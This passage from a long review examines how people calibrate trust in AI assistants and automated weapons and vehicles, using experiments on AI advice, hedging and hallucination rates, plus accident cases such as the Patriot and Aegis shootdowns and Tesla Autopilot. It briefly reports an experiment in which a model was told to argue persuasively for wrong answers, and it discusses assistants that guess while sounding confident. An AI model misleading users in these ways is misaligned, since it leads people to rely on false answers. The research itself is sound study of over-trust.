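The finding that people cannot calibrate without feedback comes only from psychology students, since everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and each had all five conversations in one sitting. People who use an assistant for months may learn from contradictions and failures that five short conversations are unlikely to reveal.

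### When an answer is always available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people's willingness to admit they don't know an answer changes when an assistant offers one. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always decline to give one.

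The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask it for advice, and in the last one its answer appeared automatically. In some groups, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
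|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped declining to answer, and they got fewer answers right than without it. Some must have given up a correct answer they could have found themselves, or never looked for it.

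The second experiment also measured confidence. Without AI or money at stake, people's confidence averaged 30 out of 100 and they were right 28% of the time, so they were well calibrated on average. With AI, their confidence averaged 76 and they were right 10% of the time.

Money helped a little. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question, people with AI asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often, and got more answers right. Based on the averages, they still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign that it did.

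The researchers argue that participants weren't delegating sensibly when they declined fewer questions, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know this. Under the payment rules, answering was worthwhile whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be right, and someone used to assistants that are good at trivia could reasonably expect better odds than that. The newer models the researchers tried did get many of the questions right. So the experiments show that people couldn't tell when the questions were too hard for the assistant, but not that they were careless with the information they had.

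### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Researchers use wrong advice because it quickly distinguishes people who copy everything an assistant writes from people who check every answer. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the two groups will look much alike, and an experiment with six questions will usually contain one error or none.

Experiments with only wrong advice can't show whether people are better or worse off with an assistant, because that depends on how often the assistant is right. Someone who gets 27% of film questions right by herself but copies every answer from the assistant would score 5% if it is right 5% of the time and 90% if it is right 90% of the time. These experiments also can't detect under-trust, since a person who rejected all advice would get a perfect score for resisting wrong advice.

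For wrong advice, Marcoccia and colleagues used genuine mistakes, on questions chosen to cause them. Jones and colleagues told a model to defend the wrong answer as persuasively as possible, which is closer to an assistant working against its user than to one making an honest mistake. Their participants could not tell the difference. In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been told to mislead them.

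Neither kind of experiment shows how vigilant people are when errors are rare. Someone who has seen hundreds of good answers may check the next one less carefully than a participant who is new to the assistant, so these experiments could underestimate how often people miss a given error in everyday use.

### Conversational manner

A friendly voice can raise people's trust in a machine without making it more reliable, and a chatty writing style seems to do the same. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible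 when the assistant was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people check information. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the information before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Only participants who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

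People who choose to verify a claim may already doubt it, so comparing them with people who choose not to verify it can't show that checking caused the doubt. The compulsory button is a fairer test because everyone in that group had to click it. All the information was false, so the experiment also can't show whether checking makes people trust true information more, as it should.

### What a model knows and what its words convey

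Changing how an assistant expresses itself can improve users' calibration, but only if the language model has useful information about its own reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that models have this information but users mostly don't receive it.

In one study, researchers gave models multiple-choice and trivia questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer being correct. They then showed people the question and the model's written explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 122 participants usually overestimated the accuracy of the models, which were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

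To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by how confident people were in them, then compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If people give 60 answers 90% confidence and 60% of those are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. If they give another 40 answers 50% confidence and 45% are right, the gap is five points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 20 points. When people judged GPT-3.5's answers, their error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

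To measure discrimination, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, and people's ratings scored about 59% or 60%. The probabilities contained much better information about which answers were doubtful than the models' explanations conveyed.

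A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". Confidence also rose with length, but people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read a single sentence. A company that trains its assistant to write longer answers because users like them may therefore raise trust without raising reliability.

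Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. The researchers found this by selecting cases from their existing data in which the wording happened to match, not by testing new participants. As with some numerical confidence displays, better calibration did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to improve on a doubtful answer. Better calibration could still help users who can look the answer up or ask someone else.

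People also interpret verbal hedges imprecisely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia game relied on answers phrased in different ways.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
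| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The large differences are a problem for anyone designing an honest assistant, because a model that is 90% confident could truthfully write "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", and almost nobody would use its answer. Most people relied on answers that didn't state any level of certainty, such as "I would answer it's", so leaving it out is not neutral.

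### Saying "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in AI answers to medical questions. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no questions and could search the internet. One group had no AI. The others also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the AI answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

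| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, we can estimate how often users accepted its right and wrong answers. They accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers without hedges and about half with first-person hedges. Both groups accepted nearly all the right answers.

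This success is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Participants who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%). The hedges may have made them more careful in general, though they also searched the internet more often after a hedged answer.

Random hedges would be less useful with a better assistant. If 95% of its answers were right, most hedges would prompt people to check a correct answer, and users might learn to ignore them. Even in this experiment, hedging only brought people back to about the accuracy of those who had no AI. It also made them less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

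In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues added the same disclaimer to every piece of advice about LSAT questions, reminding people to verify the information. People followed 71% of the good advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with 66% without the disclaimer, and resisted 56% of the bad advice, compared with 44%. They were 1.62 times as likely to follow good advice as bad advice, up from 1.17 times without the disclaimer.

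This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bo and colleagues compared this ratio twelve times and only one comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04), which could easily happen by chance. They tested three methods on the LSAT questions and on guessing the number of beans in a jar, and scored the bean guesses in three ways. People saw the reminder on only four questions, too few to show whether they would stop noticing it. Jones and colleagues had also told their participants that the adviser might be wrong, and when participants got no feedback, about nine in ten of those who felt unsure still switched to its answer.

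### How often assistants guess

An assistant can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between 4% and 59% is very large.

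The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both this figure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, and how much the model knows. For example, a model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and answers 59% of the rest wrongly would give about 92 answers, 13% of them wrong. A model that knows only 50 and answers 4% of the rest wrongly would give 52 answers, 4% of them wrong. The first model is more useful if the user can check its answers; otherwise, the second is.

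Users who switch between assistants that guess at different rates need to adjust how much they trust each one's answers. When an assistant seldom guesses, the fact that it answers at all is good evidence that the answer is correct. Someone who learns this from one assistant and applies it to another that guesses more than half the time will trust the second far too much.

### What developers ask of their models

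Two large developers have published documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This is better than hedging every answer, which would amount to a general disclaimer. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

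Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It accepts people relying on AI for things they can't check themselves, as they do on a doctor or an encyclopaedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability.

These documents state the companies' aims. A model that answers half or more of the questions it doesn't know meets neither standard unless it makes clear that it is guessing. The constitution's condition about trust, which is close to Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust, also depends on more than the model's honesty. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people adjusted their reliance to an adviser's record only when someone showed them the correct answers. An assistant can help users check its answers by giving them a source to read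 or a test to run, but users still have to do the checking.

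## Evidence from systems in use

An air-defence crew that trusts a system too much can kill someone, while participants in most experiments lose only a few points or cents for the same mistake. Accident investigations and studies of daily use can cover such high-stakes mistakes, as well as trained professionals and people with months or years of experience, whom experimenters seldom recruit. They also provide evidence missing from the survey of 96 papers, which found no field studies.

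Evidence from systems in use is harder to interpret, though. Nobody assigns one crew to trust a system and another to doubt it, so investigators have to infer what difference trust made. Often nobody knows how reliable the system was in the conditions where people used it. Investigators also mostly study cases that ended badly, and they seldom report on a crew that recognises a false alarm and holds its fire.

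### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, identifies aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Its batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the object with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of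 engagement allowed.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about what else was flying nearby. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to identify false alarms.

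The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, and estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) In ten seconds a crew can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows, whereas a minute would give them time to look for contrary evidence.

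On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. Accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official version, in which staff at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each other's reports made them more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

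In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later study of Patriot crews, gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley writes that radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

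Agreement between the batteries may have been much weaker evidence than the operators thought. Jeffrey Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars close to each other could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If two radars each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 times, independently of each other, both will be wrong about once in a million times. But if the same interference affects both, the second report adds almost nothing to the first.

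### How reliable Patriot was

A US Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. It judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documents 23 Iraqi launches, but Patriot engaged only the missiles that threatened areas it was defending. Including the two engagements of friendly aircraft brings the total to 11, and Patriot's reliability depends heavily on which cases we count.

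| Cases counted | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 2 of 41,000 | 99.995% |
| All engagements | 2 of 11 | 82% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 of 1 | 0% |

A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how reliable the system is for the kind of target on its screen, and one or ten cases are far too few to estimate that. The table also omits false missiles that crews saw and rejected, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor the task force gives their number in its published summary. If crews rejected 50, the system was much less reliable than the table suggests, and the crews were good at telling its correct classifications from its wrong ones. If they rejected none, the table omits no such errors, and the crews failed to catch any of the false missiles.

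With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier would have been wrong in a large share of its missile reports. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its reports would have been wrong. With 900 real missiles and the same number of friendly sorties, fewer than 1% would have been wrong. The task force similarly argued that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

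### Where the crews' trust came from

The best-known description of the crews' attitude, "unwarranted trust in automation", predates the Army Research Laboratory's study of the problem. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, used the phrase when he asked the laboratory for the study in 2004, according to Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley's team came to agree with Vane's diagnosis, concluding that crews had relied uncritically on the system.

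The Army's own board of inquiry provides some separate support, as it criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Its reports are classified, however, and these phrases reached the public through Hawley.

Hawley traces the trouble to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use this mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army considered the results a triumph and began to rely on automatic operation.

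This growing reliance followed Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in combat, but that success showed little about whether the system could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit, and there were informal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. Later tests confirmed that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but Hawley found that these results never reached crew training. The Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience.

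Nobody measured how reliable the crews thought Patriot was. If they trusted it completely, they were following what their instructors had taught them, and had little evidence of their own that the system could fail. The Army did have such evidence, because testers had found a kind of situation in which the system failed. Instructors could have staged that situation in training.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in a 1992 paper. This makes his explanation of the accidents more credible than one invented afterward, but he is not a neutral witness, because he interpreted the accidents using a theory he already held.

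### What the Army changed

Hawley's team recommended giving operators effective control over firing decisions and developing much more expert crews. The Army acted more fully on the first recommendation. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a target without an operator's explicit consent. This gives crews the second look they had wanted from standby, without the risk that an order to get ready will fire a missile.

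Progress on expertise was slower. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. The team also tried a new kind of course on one operational unit, with expert instructors leading repeated practice. According to Armed Forces Journal, the results were good and other units could then buy the equipment, but there was little effort to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the more important part. Crews also kept changing jobs before they could become proficient, which takes several years.

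The crews in an operational test of new Patriot software in about 2006 completed their scheduled training without reaching its performance goals. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. This shows that the new software was not enough by itself, but not that expert training fails, because these crews hadn't received it. In 2017, Hawley wrote that courses were still not substantially longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

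The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could hit before permission arrived. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out whether waiting for permission would have let one through. Hawley also warns of under-trust, because operators who supervised every engagement too closely could not keep up with a mass missile attack.

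### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's comparable system, Aegis, can also identify and engage targets automatically. According to CSET, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy prefers human decisions. Several trained sailors work on identifying a radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that IFF equipment may be faulty, but also tells them that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the correct reply.

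In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. CSET treats this as a failure to interpret a system's output correctly under extreme stress.

*Machine Failing* describes another possible explanation, a reconstruction in which Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Crew members who looked up the old number would have seen a real descent, but by the wrong aircraft. If so, the problem was that they didn't know the number had been reassigned, not that they trusted Aegis too much or too little.

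In December 2024, shortly after CSET published its comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Its crew mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. Both airmen ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system was not working and that the sailors on duty did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting.

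The crew also had contrary evidence that they did not use. One of the airmen radioed "Stop shooting at us", and according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a mistake. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

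These cases show that keeping people in charge of the decision gives limited protection when those people have bad information and don't know it. The cases can't show which service's approach is safer, because the accidents happened in different wars and we don't know how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without incident.

### Misplaced trust or bad software

Jeffrey Ding argues that accounts of these accidents focus too much on the crews. In his view, the more important decisions came years earlier, when the military and its contractors set a system's requirements, built it and let operators try it only near the end, when faults were too expensive to correct. He points out that problems with Patriot's IFF had appeared in many exercises before 2003, and doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, because the crews had so little time and information.

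One way to test this explanation is to change one factor at a time and ask whether the accident would still have happened. In the Tornado case, the British board concluded that a working IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown, and thought that the crew would probably have avoided it by waiting. Better equipment or a more cautious firing doctrine could each have saved the aircraft, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause.

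The F/A-18 case gives Ding's explanation more support. If Hawley's account is right, commanders had already become warier of the system, which is why the launchers were on standby. Their lower trust did not help, because the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" either didn't know that this would fire a missile or had forgotten. He needed to understand how the system worked, or to have controls that made the mistake impossible.

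A third Patriot failure supports the same conclusion. In 1991, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers because a timing error had made Patriot lose precision after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed operators would restart the computer often enough. The software error and a lack of information together caused the failure. Operators who knew that the system became less accurate the longer it ran could have restarted it.

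Ding's broader claim, that this way of developing software makes accidents more likely, is harder to establish. He finds the same development process behind all three accidents he examines, but he also says that military software is typically developed this way. The process must therefore also have produced many systems that had no serious accidents. His one contrasting case is software that the Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed problems within hours, but a 17-day airlift is a limited comparison for a weapon.

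The two explanations also overlap. Bad software lowered Patriot's reliability, and training kept crews from finding out, so both contributed to over-trust. Hawley himself traces the crews' mistakes to earlier decisions by engineers, testers and commanders. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the system had performed as designed. That could be true under either explanation, since the design included the broad criteria that a Tornado could meet.

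Better software would have been the more dependable fix, because it works even when a crew has no time to think. But telling crews about known faults would have been quicker and could have happened before the war.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls a car's speed, but the driver must supervise it. In 2016, shortly before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, the company's president tested the system. In an email quoted by CSET, he said he had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls. He had learned from faultless drives how the system usually performed, but almost nothing about its rare failures.

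The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that "Autopilot's design was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software remotely. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

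In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into the steering feature and the update. When CSET published its report in November 2024, it was still unclear how well the changes worked. Drivers received no training with the update, only written notes that they could ignore.

NHTSA's findings are good evidence that some drivers paid dangerously little attention, but they can't show how common over-trust was. Drivers who noticed Autopilot making a mistake and took the wheel in time don't appear in crash reports. The reports also can't distinguish drivers who thought Autopilot would not fail from drivers who knew it might and were too tired or distracted to watch.

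The remedy targets behaviour, so a driver may keep her hands on the wheel only to avoid losing the feature, while trusting it as much as before. Keeping them there could still save her life. To find out whether drivers had also become better calibrated, investigators would need to compare where they looked and when they took over on roads where the system often needs help and roads where it seldom does. If experienced drivers relaxed only on the second kind of road, they would have learned something about the system, whereas relaxing equally on both would mean they had become complacent.

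### People who use chatbots every day

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) studied what chatbot users had learned from encountering false answers. They surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. About four in five used language models at least weekly, and about two thirds of users said they had come across false answers.

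When asked how false answers had affected their trust, 49% of users said it had not changed, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some who reported a significant loss lost trust only after seeing an example of a false answer in the survey. 38% of users said they always checked the chatbot's answers, 51% said they checked some and 11% said they checked none.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that experience with errors leads people to calibrate their trust to the situation. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that many people say they check more when more is at stake. One participant reported trusting the information completely when it was all right to be wrong, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate because the answer matters more, so someone with calibrated trust would estimate the same reliability for the same question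 whatever the stakes. It is still sensible to check important answers more carefully.

A user's trust may also stay the same for different reasons. She may have always expected one answer in ten to be wrong and found that one in ten is, or she may not have noticed the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers didn't measure the chatbots' accuracy or what participants actually did, and some answers contradicted each other. For instance, some people said they always checked but also said they accepted summaries without question.

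Several participants relied on intuition and checked an answer only if it seemed odd. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a quick filter when checking isn't feasible, but warn that it can mislead. It can also make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is, because the answers users check are a biased sample. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, of which ten are wrong but only four look wrong. If she checks only the answers that look wrong, she will find four errors and conclude that the chatbot is 96% reliable, when the true figure is 90%. She may then rely on it more and check even less.

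### Telling learning from complacency in usage logs

Ryser and colleagues suggest combining surveys with chat logs and following people over time. Logs would show what users do, but a fall in checking could still have opposite explanations. For example, a hypothetical programmer uses an AI agent to write code and approves its changes with or without reading them. Of every 1,000 changes, 800 are routine and contain eight errors, and 200 are risky and contain 40. In this example, she catches every error in the changes she reads.

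| | Routine changes read | Risky changes read | All changes read | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10 |
| Sixth month, if she has learned | 15% | 90% | 30% | 11 |
| Sixth month, if she is complacent | 30% | 30% | 30% | 34 |

A log of only how often she approves changes unread would look the same in both versions of the sixth month. She has saved most of her reading time and misses about one more error than before in the first version, but misses more than three times as many errors as before in the second.

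An auditor could tell whether she had learned or become complacent by sorting changes by risk and having someone else examine a random sample of those she approved. The sample would have to be large, because she would miss about one error per 100 changes if she had learned and about three if she were complacent, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 100. The log should also record which version of the agent she used, because reading less is reasonable if a new version makes fewer mistakes.

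Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. A user who stops an agent more often as she gains experience may trust it less, or may have learned to let it work alone and step in when it goes wrong. Researchers would have to check whether she interrupts more often when the agent is making a mistake than when it is not.

### What opinion polls leave out

Polls reach far more people than accident investigations or interviews, but they usually measure how much people trust AI systems, not how reliable those systems are. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. This could indicate over-trust, depending on which systems they used, for what, and how often the output was wrong. An employee who asks for ten possible names for a meeting room has much less to check than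 one who copies legal citations into a contract.

More than half of the employees in the same survey reported mistakes at work from relying too much on AI. This is better evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show how often the mistakes happen, because someone who made one in a year of daily use counts the same as someone who makes one every week. The poll also misses mistakes that nobody noticed and useful answers that people rejected because they trusted AI too little.

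Poll results can differ because of who answers and how pollsters word the question. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 index by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany checked AI-generated content, yet 89% of their own participants said they checked at least some answers. They recruited through their university, email and LinkedIn, which may have attracted people interested in the subject.

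A rise in trust from one year to the next would also be hard to judge, since AI systems improve too. If the share of people who trust AI rose from 40% to 50% while the systems' error rate halved, people could under-trust AI by more than before. Pollsters could measure calibration by asking people to estimate how many of 100 specified questions a particular assistant would answer correctly, then asking the assistant the same questions.
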